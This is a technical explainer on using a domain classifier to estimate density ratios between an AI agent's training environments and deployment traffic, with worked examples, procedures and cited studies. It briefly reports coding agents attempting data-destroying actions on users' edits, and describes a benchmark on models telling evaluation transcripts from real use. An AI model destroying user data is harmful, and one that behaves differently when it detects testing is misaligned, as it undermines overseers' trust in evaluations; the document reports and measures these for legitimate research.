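# Estimating the density ratio between an AI agent's training environments and its deployment traffic with a domain classifier

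## What is the density ratio between training and deployment, and why estimate it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It reads and edits files, runs commands, searches the web or clicks through a site until it finishes the task or stops. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each practice task several times and the training software updates it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Because developers choose the practice tasks and users choose the real ones, the two sets never quite match.

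The density ratio measures the mismatch between training and deployment for each situation x. It is the probability of meeting x in deployment divided by the probability of meeting x in training. A ratio of 3 means that x is three times as common in deployment as in training, and a ratio of 0.01 means that it is a hundred times rarer. A developer who knows the ratio can use it to weight the training data so that its averages match those in deployment.

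An episode is one run of an agent on a task, from the first instruction to the last action. The context is everything in place before the agent first acts: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, the available tools and the starting state of the files or website. The training mix is the distribution of contexts or episodes that the training environments produce, and deployment traffic is the corresponding distribution in real use.

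### Why the two mixes differ

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that sell training environments. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds a prompt and a grader, usually a program that scores the attempt. One typical environment is a code repository with a failing test suite, where the grader runs the tests. Another is a clone of a spreadsheet application, where the grader compares the agent's pivot table with a reference solution.

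Training tasks need a grader, so they overrepresent work with a checkable result, which is much easier to turn into a task. Difficulty also affects which tasks are used. Common training algorithms compare attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Users don't filter their requests this way, so deployment traffic also includes trivial and hopeless ones.

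Even when a developer tries to copy its own traffic, its training environments end up different from it. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained its editor's coding agent with the same tools and software as the product, on a set of problems built around the most common uses. Later in training, however, it deliberately raised the share of harder problems, which it identified by signs such as the number of turns an attempt took. Differences in user behavior are harder to remove. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, points out that a developer can simulate the computer far more easily than the person directing the agent.

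Cursor gives figures only for a related comparison, between public benchmarks and tasks from its own engineers' real sessions. The median real task had a 390-character description and required changing 181 lines of code. The benchmarks had median descriptions of 1,185 to 3,055 characters, and on two of them the median change was only 7 to 10 lines. These figures compare evaluations with use, rather than training with use, and Cursor built its training problems partly to avoid this mismatch. But many training tasks follow the benchmark pattern of a repository plus failing tests, and at least some of them probably share the long, tidy prompts.

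Developers also deliberately include hazardous situations in training, where a plausible action by the agent would cause serious harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding agent, reports that earlier versions were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during training and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. The card does not give the share of training episodes that included such edits, so it is evidence that OpenAI added these situations deliberately, but not of how heavily it oversampled them.

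The reason to oversample hazards in training is that an agent that met them only as often as they occur in use would get very little practice with them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents running on the company's Claude models and found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. That figure is a share of individual tool calls, not episodes, and Claude did the labelling.

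### The definition and the reweighting identity

Write p_train(x) for the probability density of x in the training mix and p_deploy(x) for its density in deployment traffic. The density ratio is

r(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

with deployment always on top. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, define it in the same direction.

Now take any quantity f(x) that has an average: the agent's failure rate in context x, say, or its reward, or its loss. Its deployment average is

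E_deploy[f] = Σ p_deploy(x) · f(x)

= Σ p_train(x) · r(x) · f(x) = E_train[r · f]

The second line multiplies and divides by p_train(x) (for continuous x, integrals replace the sums). The deployment average of f therefore equals the training average of r · f, which a developer can compute from training episodes alone if r is known. Setting f = 1 gives a check on any estimate of the ratio, because r must average to 1 over the training mix.

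The identity needs two conditions before it says anything useful about an agent.

The first is covariate shift. In statistics, a covariate is an input, and covariate shift means that inputs differ in frequency between two settings while the outcome given an input has the same distribution in both. If x is the context, the outcome is everything that happens afterwards. The same agent, starting from the same context, must then behave the same way and get the same results in training as in deployment. Training inside the real product software helps meet this condition, but using a simulated user makes it harder to meet. If real users interrupt and change their minds while the simulated one waits politely, two episodes with identical contexts will go differently, and reweighting contexts can't correct for that.

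The second condition is that any situation with positive probability in deployment also has positive probability in training. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) states this as absolute continuity of the deployment distribution with respect to the training distribution. Without it, the ratio divides by zero, and no weighting of existing episodes can make up for a kind of situation that training never contained. Situations that occur only in training are harmless, because they get a ratio of 0 and drop out.

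### A coding agent with three kinds of context

Suppose that a coding agent encounters only three kinds of context: routine edits, tasks that require network requests, and tasks that call for a command that could destroy data, such as a request to "clean the folder". The figures below are invented. The last column is the share of episodes in which the agent does something wrong.

| Kind of context | Share of training | Share of deployment | r(x) | Failure rate |
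| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine edit | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 2% |
| Network request | 20% | 9.9% | 0.495 | 10% |
| Potentially destructive command | 20% | 0.1% | 0.005 | 30% |

The ratios average to 1 under the training distribution, as they must: 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.495 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.9 + 0.099 + 0.001 = 1.

The agent fails in 9.2% of episodes averaged over the training mix. Weighting each episode by r(x) gives 0.6 × 1.5 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.495 × 10% + 0.2 × 0.005 × 30%, or about 2.8%, which equals the failure rate in deployment. The unweighted average is more than three times as high because training overrepresents the contexts in which the agent fails most often.

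The correction costs some precision. If f varies from episode to episode with variance σ², whatever the weight, then a plain average over n episodes has variance σ²/n. A weighted average has variance σ² · Σw² / (Σw)², where w is the importance weight, the factor applied to each episode (here simply r). Matching the two expressions gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

which is roughly the number of equally weighted episodes that would give the same precision. With 10,000 training episodes, 6,000 have weight 1.5, 2,000 have weight 0.495 and 2,000 have weight 0.005. The weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to about 13,990, so the effective sample size is 100,000,000 / 13,990, or about 7,150.

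The weights undo the deliberate oversampling, so the 2,000 destructive-command episodes now count for as much as 10 ordinary ones. Even so, the effective sample size falls by less than a third, because no weight exceeds 1.5. The loss would be much larger in the reverse case. If a developer had 10,000 deployment episodes and wanted averages for the training mix, the ten destructive-command episodes would each need a weight of 200, and the effective sample size would fall to about 245. Small weights waste some data, whereas a few large ones can make an estimate depend on a handful of episodes. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) similarly warns that a predictor trained with such weights can become overly sensitive to a few data points, or even to one.

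### From measuring to fitting

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000) used the ratio to correct the fitting of a model rather than a measurement. Ordinary fitting picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training examples. Shimodaira first multiplied each example's loss by r(x), which by the identity above makes the training average an unbiased estimate of the deployment loss. *Stratified Learning* (2021) recounts his result that, as the data grows, the weighted fit converges to the parameters that minimise the deployment loss, a property statisticians call consistency.

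The unweighted fit sometimes finds the best model for deployment too. Gogolashvili and colleagues explain that this depends on whether the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth. Suppose a straight line is fitted to the curve y = x², with training inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2 and deployment inputs spread evenly from 1 to 2. The unweighted fit tends to a slope of 2 because it fits the whole training range. The weighted fit tends to a slope of 3, and its mean squared error in deployment is one sixteenth as large. If the model were a quadratic, both fits would find the true curve with enough data, and the weights would make no difference.

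*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) argues that using a flexible enough model does not remove the need for the weights. Very flexible models have large variance, so somebody still has to choose among models, usually by their scores on held-out training data. Covariate shift biases those scores unless they are weighted too. This argument seems right, and it applies to agents. Whether or not weighting helps in training a large model, a developer who compares two versions of an agent on training environments to predict which will do better in deployment needs r(x) or a substitute for it.

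### Why nobody can read the ratio off a table

Shimodaira's guarantee requires the true ratio, which the coding example simply assumed. A real system has no table of ratios to look up. According to Cursor, its agent's prompt contains a system message, the format for tool calls, information about recent files, past user messages and the current task. Hardly any two contexts that long are identical, so counting how often each one occurs in training and in deployment gives a list of ones and zeros that is useless for estimating the ratio.

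Grouping contexts into kinds helps only if the kinds are the right ones, and there is no agreed list of them. Suppose that half of the routine edits in training come with precise written specifications, compared with one in ten in deployment. Then the single ratio of 1.5 averages a ratio of 0.3 for edits with a specification and 2.7 for edits without. If the agent does worse on vague requests, the three-row table will give a deployment failure rate that is too low. A finer table would have too little data in each cell, since twenty yes-or-no attributes already make over a million cells, nearly all of them empty in a sample of 10,000 episodes. The table would also go out of date as usage changes. From about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task had risen by about 25%.

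### Why not estimate two densities and divide?

Following the definition, one could fit one probability model to the training contexts and another to the deployment contexts, then divide one density by the other. Sugiyama and colleagues call this the naive approach and say it tends to perform poorly, especially when x has many dimensions.

One problem with estimating the two densities separately is that dividing them can magnify small errors. If a context has a true training density of 0.001 and the fitted model gives 0.0005, the absolute error is tiny, but it doubles the estimated ratio of deployment to training density. The problem is much worse for long texts. A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens (words or pieces of words), so small errors compound when we fit one model to the training data and another to the deployment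 traffic and compare their probabilities. If the difference between the two models' log-probabilities is off by 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, the ratio for a 10,000-token context is wrong by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Errors that both models share would cancel, but fitting the models separately does not ensure that they share errors.

Estimating the two densities separately also wastes effort. A density model of coding contexts has to capture how Python looks, how people phrase requests and what file listings contain, but nearly all of this is the same in training and deployment and cancels in the ratio. For example, if two Gaussian distributions in 100 dimensions differ only in their means, describing either one takes 5,150 numbers: 100 for the mean and 5,050 for the spread and correlations. The logarithm of their ratio is a linear function of x, which takes only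 101 numbers.

Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009), in *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing*, connect this with what they call Vapnik's principle (after the learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik), that it is better to avoid density estimation because it is often harder than the recognition problem it is meant to help solve. For weighting training data, that means fitting r(x) directly from two samples of contexts, one from training and one from deployment. The most familiar way is to train a domain classifier, which estimates the probability that a context came from deployment, and convert that probability into a ratio.

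## How does a classifier's probability become an importance weight?

To train a domain classifier, a developer takes n_train contexts from the training mix and n_deploy contexts from deployment traffic, labels each one with its origin, and fits a model to predict the label. For any context x, the model outputs η(x), the estimated probability that x came from deployment. The developer can then compute r from η with a short calculation.

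### From odds to density ratio

Suppose that the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, and draw one context at random from the pooled data. Before anyone looks at it, the probability that it came from deployment is n_deploy / (n_train + n_deploy). Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability once x is known:

η(x) = n_deploy · p_deploy(x) / [n_deploy · p_deploy(x) + n_train · p_train(x)]

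The probability that x came from training, 1 − η(x), has the same denominator with n_train · p_train(x) on top. Dividing the first by the second cancels the denominator and leaves

η(x) / (1 − η(x)) = (n_deploy / n_train) · r(x)

so that

r(x) = (n_train / n_deploy) · η(x) / (1 − η(x))

The fraction on the right is the odds, the probability for deployment divided by the probability for training. The factor n_train / n_deploy corrects the odds for how many records the developer collected on each side. *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) derives the same formula, which replaces both densities with a model of a single yes-or-no variable.

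The coding agent in the earlier example has 10,000 training episodes and 40,000 deployment records, so the sample-size factor is 0.25. A context with η = 0.9 has odds of 9 and a weight of 2.25. A context with η = 0.8 has odds of 4 and a weight of 1, meaning that it is equally likely in training and deployment. Four fifths of the pool came from deployment, so 0.8 is the correct output for a context that gives no evidence of its origin.

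| Kind of context | Training episodes | Deployment records | Correct η | Odds | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine edit | 6,000 | 36,000 | 0.857 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Network request | 2,000 | 3,960 | 0.664 | 1.98 | 0.495 |
| Potentially destructive command | 2,000 | 40 | 0.0196 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

The weights match the ratios assumed in the example. For destructive commands, 40 of the 2,040 contexts in the pool came from deployment, so a good classifier should output about 0.02.

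The formula also works with more than two samples. *A Unified Framework for Multi-distribution Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives the multi-class version, in which the ratio of any two densities is the ratio of their class probabilities, corrected for class sizes. A developer whose training mix changes between stages could use one such classifier to compare deployment with each stage.

### Leaving out the sample-size factor

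Some recipes omit the factor n_train / n_deploy. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the odds from a logistic regression as the weight. A tutorial from Imperial College London does the same but first assumes equal sample sizes, which make the factor 1. In the coding example, omitting the factor makes every weight four times too large.

A constant factor in the weights often does no harm. It cancels in a self-normalised average, which divides Σ w · f by Σ w, and in the effective sample size.

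Omitting the sample-size factor matters wherever the absolute size of a weight matters. A developer who computes the deployment failure rate as a plain training average of w · f would get 11.3% instead of 2.8%. The omission also affects capping. Dive into Deep Learning recommends replacing any weight above some constant c with c. With c = 5, routine edits would get a weight of 6 and be capped, although their correct weight is only 1.5. Normalising afterwards can't repair this, because the cap has changed the weights relative to one another. In training with a penalty on large parameters, weights that are four times too large make the penalty count for a quarter as much against the loss.

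Many software packages can balance the classes during fitting, so that the smaller sample counts for as much as the larger one. The classifier then behaves as if both samples were the same size, so the right factor is 1. Using the ratio of sample sizes as the factor would correct for the imbalance twice.

### Why log loss, and not a label or a margin

So far η has been exactly right. Log loss is what pushes a fitted classifier in that direction. It charges the model −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If a share q of the contexts that look like x came from deployment and the model outputs p for all of them, the average charge is

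−q · log(p) − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

The derivative of the average loss with respect to p is zero only at p = q, and the curve bends upward everywhere, so the average loss is lowest only when the classifier outputs the true probability. When q = 0.8, the average loss is 0.500 for an output of 0.8, 0.526 for 0.7 and 0.545 for 0.9. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) calls a loss with this property strictly proper.

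Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, uses an earlier theorem by Menon and Ong that relates a classifier's loss to the error in its estimated density ratio. If the classes are equally likely and the loss is strictly proper (and meets some smoothness conditions), the classifier's expected loss exceeds the minimum by half of a certain distance between the true and estimated ratios. Lowering the loss therefore brings the estimate closer to the true ratio, but the choice of loss determines which errors count most. With log loss, a small absolute error counts about 1,000 times as much at a ratio of 0.1 as at a ratio of 10. This suits importance weighting poorly, because the largest weights have the most influence on an average. Zellinger designed losses that emphasize errors at large ratios instead, and tested them on choosing settings for image, text and sensor classifiers.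 Importance-weighted validation made better choices on two of three datasets when its weights came from the new losses, and a related method that combines models did better on all three. Log loss remains a sensible default, but a developer who cares mostly about underrepresented situations has some reason to try the alternatives.

Computing the weights requires the classifier's probability, because a hard label of "deployment" or "training" makes the odds infinite or zero. In the coding example, routine edits and network requests would both get the label "deployment", although their correct weights differ by a factor of three.

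Margin scores fail less obviously. A support vector machine outputs a number whose sign gives the predicted class, and it usually learns from the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is far enough on the correct side of the boundary. The score that minimises the expected hinge loss is +1 whether a context's true η is 0.6 or 0.99, although the odds are 1.5 in the first case and 99 in the second. Such a model can therefore label contexts very accurately and still be useless for weighting. *Generative Adversarial Nets from a Density Ratio Estimation Perspective* (2016) similarly notes that the theoretical guarantee for margin losses concerns classification.

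### The full procedure

1. Draw both samples at random. The training sample should follow the mix that the agent really trains on, so a task that comes up ten times as often should be ten times as likely to enter the sample.

2. Fix the representation. Decide which part of each episode the classifier receives, and convert it into features in the same way on both sides. Fang, Lu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, argue that weight estimation works badly on complex raw data and needs a trained feature extractor first.

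3. Split the data by user and by environment, so that all records from one user fall in the same part, and likewise all episodes from one environment. Contexts from the same source share file names and stock phrases. A random split puts near-copies on both sides, and the held-out score then overstates how well the classifier handles new contexts.

4. Fit the classifier with log loss and regularisation, which is a penalty on large coefficients. Bickel and colleagues describe how to set the penalty without any labels from deployment: hold out part of both samples and choose the strength that gives the held-out domain labels the highest likelihood.

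5. Predict each training example's weight from a model that did not learn from that example. This is cross-fitting. With five folds of equal size, each classifier learns from 8,000 training episodes and 32,000 deployment records and then scores the 2,000 training episodes left out.

6. Recalibrate if the probabilities disagree with the frequencies in held-out data. Small errors matter near the top of the scale: in the coding example, an output of 0.95 instead of 0.9 raises the weight from 2.25 to 4.75.

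7. Convert the probabilities to odds and multiply by the sample-size factor. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the class sizes of each fold's own fitting data. If a split by environment leaves 7,000 training episodes and 33,000 deployment records for one of the classifiers, its factor is 0.21 and not 0.25.

8. Look at the average weight over the training sample, then divide by it. The average should already be close to 1. A value near 4 in the coding example means that somebody forgot the sample-size factor, while 1.6 points to poor probabilities or too little data. Normalising first would hide both.

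9. Inspect the result. Compute the effective sample size, read the episodes with the largest and smallest weights, and check whether the weighted training data resembles deployment in ways that are easy to count. In the coding example, network requests should make up about 9.9% of the weighted episodes.

Cross-fitting is the easiest of these steps to skip and one of the most important. A flexible classifier can memorise its training episodes and output an η near 0 for all of them. Nearly every weight then falls towards zero, and the few episodes it failed to memorise dominate the average. *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that cross-fitting density ratios reduces overfitting and keeps the ratio estimate separate from the later calculation. Two folds are enough in principle. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy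 Loss* (2025) splits the training side in half and weights each half with the classifier fitted on the other.

Splitting by environment can inflate some weights, though. If one environment supplies all the spreadsheet tasks, a classifier trained without it has spreadsheet examples only from deployment. It therefore gives the held-out spreadsheet tasks very large weights, even if spreadsheets are equally common in training and deployment. Such an environment is better split by task, with all copies of a task kept together. Comparing the weights from both kinds of split would show which environments have this problem.

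Even a careful version of the procedure can produce extreme weights. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns that classifier-based weights are sensitive to calibration and can have high variance when the two datasets share few situations. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), which takes its odds from a random forest (a collection of decision trees), clips the weights at their 5th and 95th percentiles for this reason.

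### Logistic regression or a fine-tuned language model?

The simplest classifier for text starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a pre-trained model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Logistic regression adds up these numbers, each multiplied by a coefficient, and converts the sum into a probability. If z(x) is the embedding, v the coefficients and b a constant, the estimated ratio satisfies

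log r(x) = log(n_train / n_deploy) + b + v · z(x)

With a 384-number embedding, the classifier has only 385 parameters to learn from the 50,000 records. Fitting it takes little computation, even with cross-fitting. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. If it excludes b, it also pulls the weights towards a common value, which is a fairly safe kind of error.

The embedding limits this approach. A request to clean a folder may get nearly the same embedding whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a database. If those two cases have different ratios, logistic regression can only return a value in between. *Multiply Robust Estimation for Local Distribution Shifts with Multiple Domains* (Wilkins-Reeves, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for tabular data. It suggests extending the method to text with embeddings from a large pre-trained model, but advises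 care in choosing a weight estimator for such high-dimensional features.

A fine-tuned language model avoids the fixed embedding. The developer trains it to predict the domain label from the full text of the context, so it can learn from any detail that fits in its input, including details with no bearing on the agent's behavior. If every training environment uses the same placeholder user name, the model can identify training contexts from the name alone and output an η near 0 for all of them. This is strictly correct, because contexts with that name never occur in deployment, but the resulting weights are useless. Logistic regression can pick up such traces too, but only if they affect the embedding. A fine-tuned model also has far more parameters, which makes it easier to memorise the data, and five-fold cross-fitting requires fine-tuning it five times.

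There is little direct evidence on which classifier to use. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared logistic regression, a small neural network and XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) on the same embeddings and found similar results. It did not test a fine-tuned language model. This suggests that the type of classifier matters less than one might expect once the embedding is fixed, but it can't show what information the embedding has lost. It seems reasonable to start with logistic regression and use a fine-tuned model as a check. If the fine-tuned model gives very different weights, reading the episodes where the two models disagree should show whether it has detected a real difference in the tasks or only a placeholder name.

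### The original experiments

Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer first presented their approach in the 2007 conference paper *Discriminative Learning for Differing Training and Test Distributions*, where they fitted the domain classifier and the final model in one optimisation. The 2009 paper added the two-stage method that the procedure above follows, which fits the domain classifier first and then trains the final model on weighted examples. The underlying formula is older, and Bickel and colleagues point out that Prentice and Pyke used something similar in 1979 for case-control studies, which compare sick and healthy people to estimate how much an exposure such as smoking raises the risk of disease.

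Their main test was spam filtering. The filter was trained on 1,000 labelled emails from various sources and then tested on one of nine personal inboxes. The method also received between 32 and 2,048 unlabelled emails from that inbox. They measured error as one minus the AUROC, where AUROC is the probability that the filter ranks a random spam email above a random legitimate one. With about a thousand unlabelled emails, the best joint version cut this error by 30% on average. The unweighted filter already had an AUROC of 0.994, so the absolute gain was only about 0.002. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing them did no better than using no weights, which fits the earlier argument against that approach.

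A second test used a classifier trained on computer science papers from before 1996 and applied to later ones. The joint models cut the error by 15%. A third test, on detecting landmines in different terrains, gave small improvements over an unweighted AUROC of 0.64.

On the spam data, the two-stage method performed about as well as joint fitting when the final model was a logistic regression, and slightly worse with an exponential loss. The two-stage method is more practical for a developer because it works with any training procedure that can scale the loss of each example, while joint fitting would require building the domain classifier into the agent's own training.

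### Two recent uses

Recent work uses the method to measure systems as well as train them. Lin and colleagues applied it to conformal prediction, in which a model returns a set of answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%. Conformal prediction scores each labelled calibration question by how little probability the model gave to the right answer, and takes roughly the 90th percentile of these scores as a cutoff. For a new question, the set includes every answer that scores below the cutoff. The 90% guarantee fails if the new questions come from a different distribution from the calibration questions.

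Lin and colleagues tested 16 open-source language models on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects from a version of the MMLU benchmark. For each of the 272 ordered pairs of subjects, they used one subject to set the cutoff for including an answer in the prediction set, then tested that cutoff on the other. They turned each question into a 384-number embedding and trained XGBoost to tell the two subjects apart. They then weighted each calibration question by the classifier's odds that it came from the test subject, corrected for sample size. Without weights, every model had pairs of subjects where coverage, the share of sets containing the right answer, was much less than 90%. Weighting raised median coverage for all 16 models but made the sets somewhat larger.

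Some of this improvement comes from an imaginary calibration question that Lin and colleagues added, with an infinitely bad score and a weight equal to the largest real one. This question always pushes the cutoff up. By their bounds, with an effective sample size of 100 it can hold up to 9% of the total weight, enough to move the cutoff from the 90th to about the 99th percentile of the real scores. They argue that the method does more than enlarge every set, because coverage rose most where it had been worst. But the extra question also tends to carry more weight when the subjects are far apart and the effective sample size is small, so this pattern doesn't separate its effect from that of the density ratio. When they reduced the extra question's weight, coverage could again fall short on the pairs with the largest shifts.

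Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, tested the weights on a problem with a known answer. They treated 1,620 ten-second recordings of 15 kinds of place as an audio classifier's deployment data, pretended that only a subset was labelled, and used that subset to estimate the classifier's accuracy on all 1,620. They chose the subsets with five selection strategies, in sizes from 50 to 1,550, and did 500 runs for each setting. They then trained a logistic regression on the classifier's 100-dimensional embeddings to distinguish the labelled subset from the full pool. They used the odds as weights without the sample-size factor, which was harmless because they divided the weights by their mean.

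The results depended heavily on how the subset was chosen. One strategy picked recordings as different from one another as possible, which made the unweighted accuracy too low. With up to 300 labels, the logistic regression weights brought it close to the true value, closer than the two rival methods did. When the strategy picked a typical recording from each cluster, the logistic regression weights overshot the true accuracy by a wide margin.

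The weights corrected nothing in subsets of the recordings where classifier confidence was lowest, probably because those subsets contained hardly any easy recordings to give a larger weight.

Neither experiment involves agents or compares training environments with deployment traffic. Lin and colleagues compared one benchmark subject with another, and Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues compared part of a dataset with the whole. In the audio test, the sampled and full data came from the same recordings, with the same labels and microphones, so the covariate shift assumption was much safer than it would be for simulated and real users.

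## Which part of an episode should the classifier see?

The classifier should get the context and, for most purposes, nothing after it. Deployment logs usually contain whole episodes, with every command the agent ran, every file it read and every reply from the user. Giving the classifier all of this text makes training and deployment easier to tell apart, but it is usually a mistake when the goal is to weight a training mix.

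### The three factors of an episode's probability

Let c be the context, a_t the agent's action at step t, o_t the environment's response (a command's output, a web page or a user's reply) and h_t everything that came before a_t. The probability of a whole episode x is then

p(x) = p(c) · Π π(a_t | h_t) · Π P(o_t | h_t, a_t)

where Π multiplies over all the steps. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action, and P gives the probability of each response.

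All three factors can differ between training and deployment. Training episodes come from the agent that the developer is training now, with policy π_new. Deployment logs come from an older model, with policy π_log. The density ratio of whole episodes is therefore a product of three ratios:

r(x) = [p_deploy(c) / p_train(c)] · Π [π_log(a_t | h_t) / π_new(a_t | h_t)] · Π [P_deploy(o_t | h_t, a_t) / P_train(o_t | h_t, a_t)]

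From left to right, these are the context ratio, the policy ratio and the environment ratio.

The developer wants to know how the new agent will do in deployment, where it will still follow π_new. An episode there has probability p_deploy(c) · Π π_new · Π P_deploy. Dividing this by the probability of the same episode in training cancels the policy terms and leaves the context ratio times the environment ratio. If the environment responds the same way in training and deployment, as covariate shift requires, only the context ratio remains.

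Including the policy ratio would reweight the training data towards the older model's behavior. Suppose that on tasks that call for a destructive command, the older model asked for confirmation 30% of the time and the new agent asks 90% of the time. The policy ratio is 0.3/0.9, or a third, for episodes in which the new agent asks, and 0.7/0.1, or 7, for those in which it doesn't. Each episode without confirmation therefore gets 21 times the weight of one with it. In the weighted data, the agent goes ahead without confirmation on 70% of these tasks, just as the older model did, so any failure rate computed from that data reflects the behavior of the model that the developer is about to replace.

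The policy ratio is also unstable over long episodes. If each of 50 actions were 10% more likely under the older model, the ratio would be 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

### A different ratio inside PPO

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and its relatives divide the current policy's probability of an action by its probability under the slightly earlier version that generated the episode. This ratio of two policies corrects for changes in the model between producing an episode and learning from it. The training software can compute both probabilities from the model itself, so it doesn't need a classifier. The probabilities of the contexts and the environment's responses are the same in the numerator and denominator and cancel, so PPO's ratio contains no information about how common a context is in deployment.

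Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents*, use "density ratio" for a different quantity, the trained policy's probability of an agent's actions divided by a reference policy's. They multiply this ratio across turns, leave out the environment's responses and give more influence to turns where the reference model was less confident. Their ratio is used to decide which actions to learn from within an episode, while the context ratio sets how much the whole episode should count. A developer can use both in the same update.

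### What the classifier learns from whole transcripts

If every deployment record comes from an older model and every training episode from a newer one, a classifier that sees the agent's messages can tell the two sets apart by which model wrote them, without comparing the situations.

Recognising which model wrote a text is fairly easy. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (*Every Model Leaves a Trace*, 2026) gave the same 799 prompts to models from eight families and trained a logistic regression to name the source of each answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. After they cut the openings and endings and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation, it was right 67.0% of the time. When they also had a language model paraphrase each answer in full, it was right 55.9% of the time. Cutting the transcript short may not help much either, since *Idiosyncrasies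 in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first few tokens of an answer already carry some of this signal.

A developer's old and new models are usually closely related, which makes them harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, Modarres and colleagues' classifier was right 61% to 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. But that accuracy is for a single answer, and an agent's episode can contain dozens of messages, which together probably give a classifier more evidence.

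*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in transcripts that include agents' work. It compares deployment with evaluations, not with training environments, and it uses language models as judges instead of training a classifier. Of its 746 transcripts, 413 come from 29 evaluations and 333 from real use, mostly public chats and coding sessions that users had shared. The judge model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Li and colleagues used a fifth of the data to pick each judge's questions from a pool of 20. A transcript's score is the share of answers that indicate an evaluation.

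Across the 12 judge models tested, the AUROC for ranking evaluation transcripts above deployment transcripts ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that separation may come from the make-up of the data, because about 24% of the evaluation transcripts involve agents, compared with 44% of the deployment transcripts.

Li and colleagues' most useful result for weighting concerns deployment transcripts alone. They took coding sessions from six models and had the same six models judge how deployment-like all of them were, with about 50 transcripts for each pairing. Which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, though it should have explained none because every transcript came from real use. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most deployment-like, by an average of 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1.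 Judges hardly favoured their own model family, so self-recognition doesn't explain this.

Replacing some of the older model's words with the new model's may not be enough to remove the older model's influence. Li and colleagues removed between one and nine messages from the end of each conversation and had the judge model write new ones. The identity of the original author still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variance, with no steady decline as they replaced more messages, probably because the earlier messages were still there.

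Removing the original model's responses altogether worked better. They cut each conversation down to the user's first message plus one response. Which model the conversation came from explained 2.8% of the variance when that response was the original, but only 1.0% when the judge wrote it instead. The order also reversed, and the tasks that users had given to Opus 4.5 now looked the most like evaluations. The model's style had hidden a difference between the users' requests, which is the kind of difference that a context ratio should measure.

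Li and colleagues also offer a statistical correction that partly aligns the scores of transcripts from different model families. It moved AUROC closer to the value they got using only deployment transcripts from the judge's own family. However, they designed it to fix rankings, while importance weights need correct probabilities. For weighting, deleting everything after the context is simpler.

In long sessions, a developer might want to treat a user's third request as the start of a new task, but by then the older model has written two rounds of replies. The regeneration experiment suggests that rewriting the last few replies won't remove that model's traces. It seems safer to give the classifier the user's messages and the current state of the files, but not the replies, although some traces will remain in the files and in users' complaints about earlier mistakes.

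### How much of the context to use

Now let x stand for a context, and write z for the features of x that the classifier receives, such as an embedding or a list of attributes. Even a perfect classifier can then only return the ratio for z:

r(z) = p_deploy(z) / p_train(z) = E_train[r(x) | z]

The second equality holds because p_deploy(z) is the sum of p_train(x) · r(x) over all contexts with features z. Dividing by p_train(z) gives the average of the true ratio r(x) over training contexts with those features, and every context with features z gets this average.

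Coarse features therefore give less variable weights and a larger effective sample size, but they correct only for what z captures. In the coding example, routine edits had a ratio of 0.3 with a precise specification and 2.7 without one. If z records only the kind of task, all routine edits get a weight of 1.5, and the effective sample size is about 7,150. Adding the specification to z reduces the effective sample size to about 4,420.

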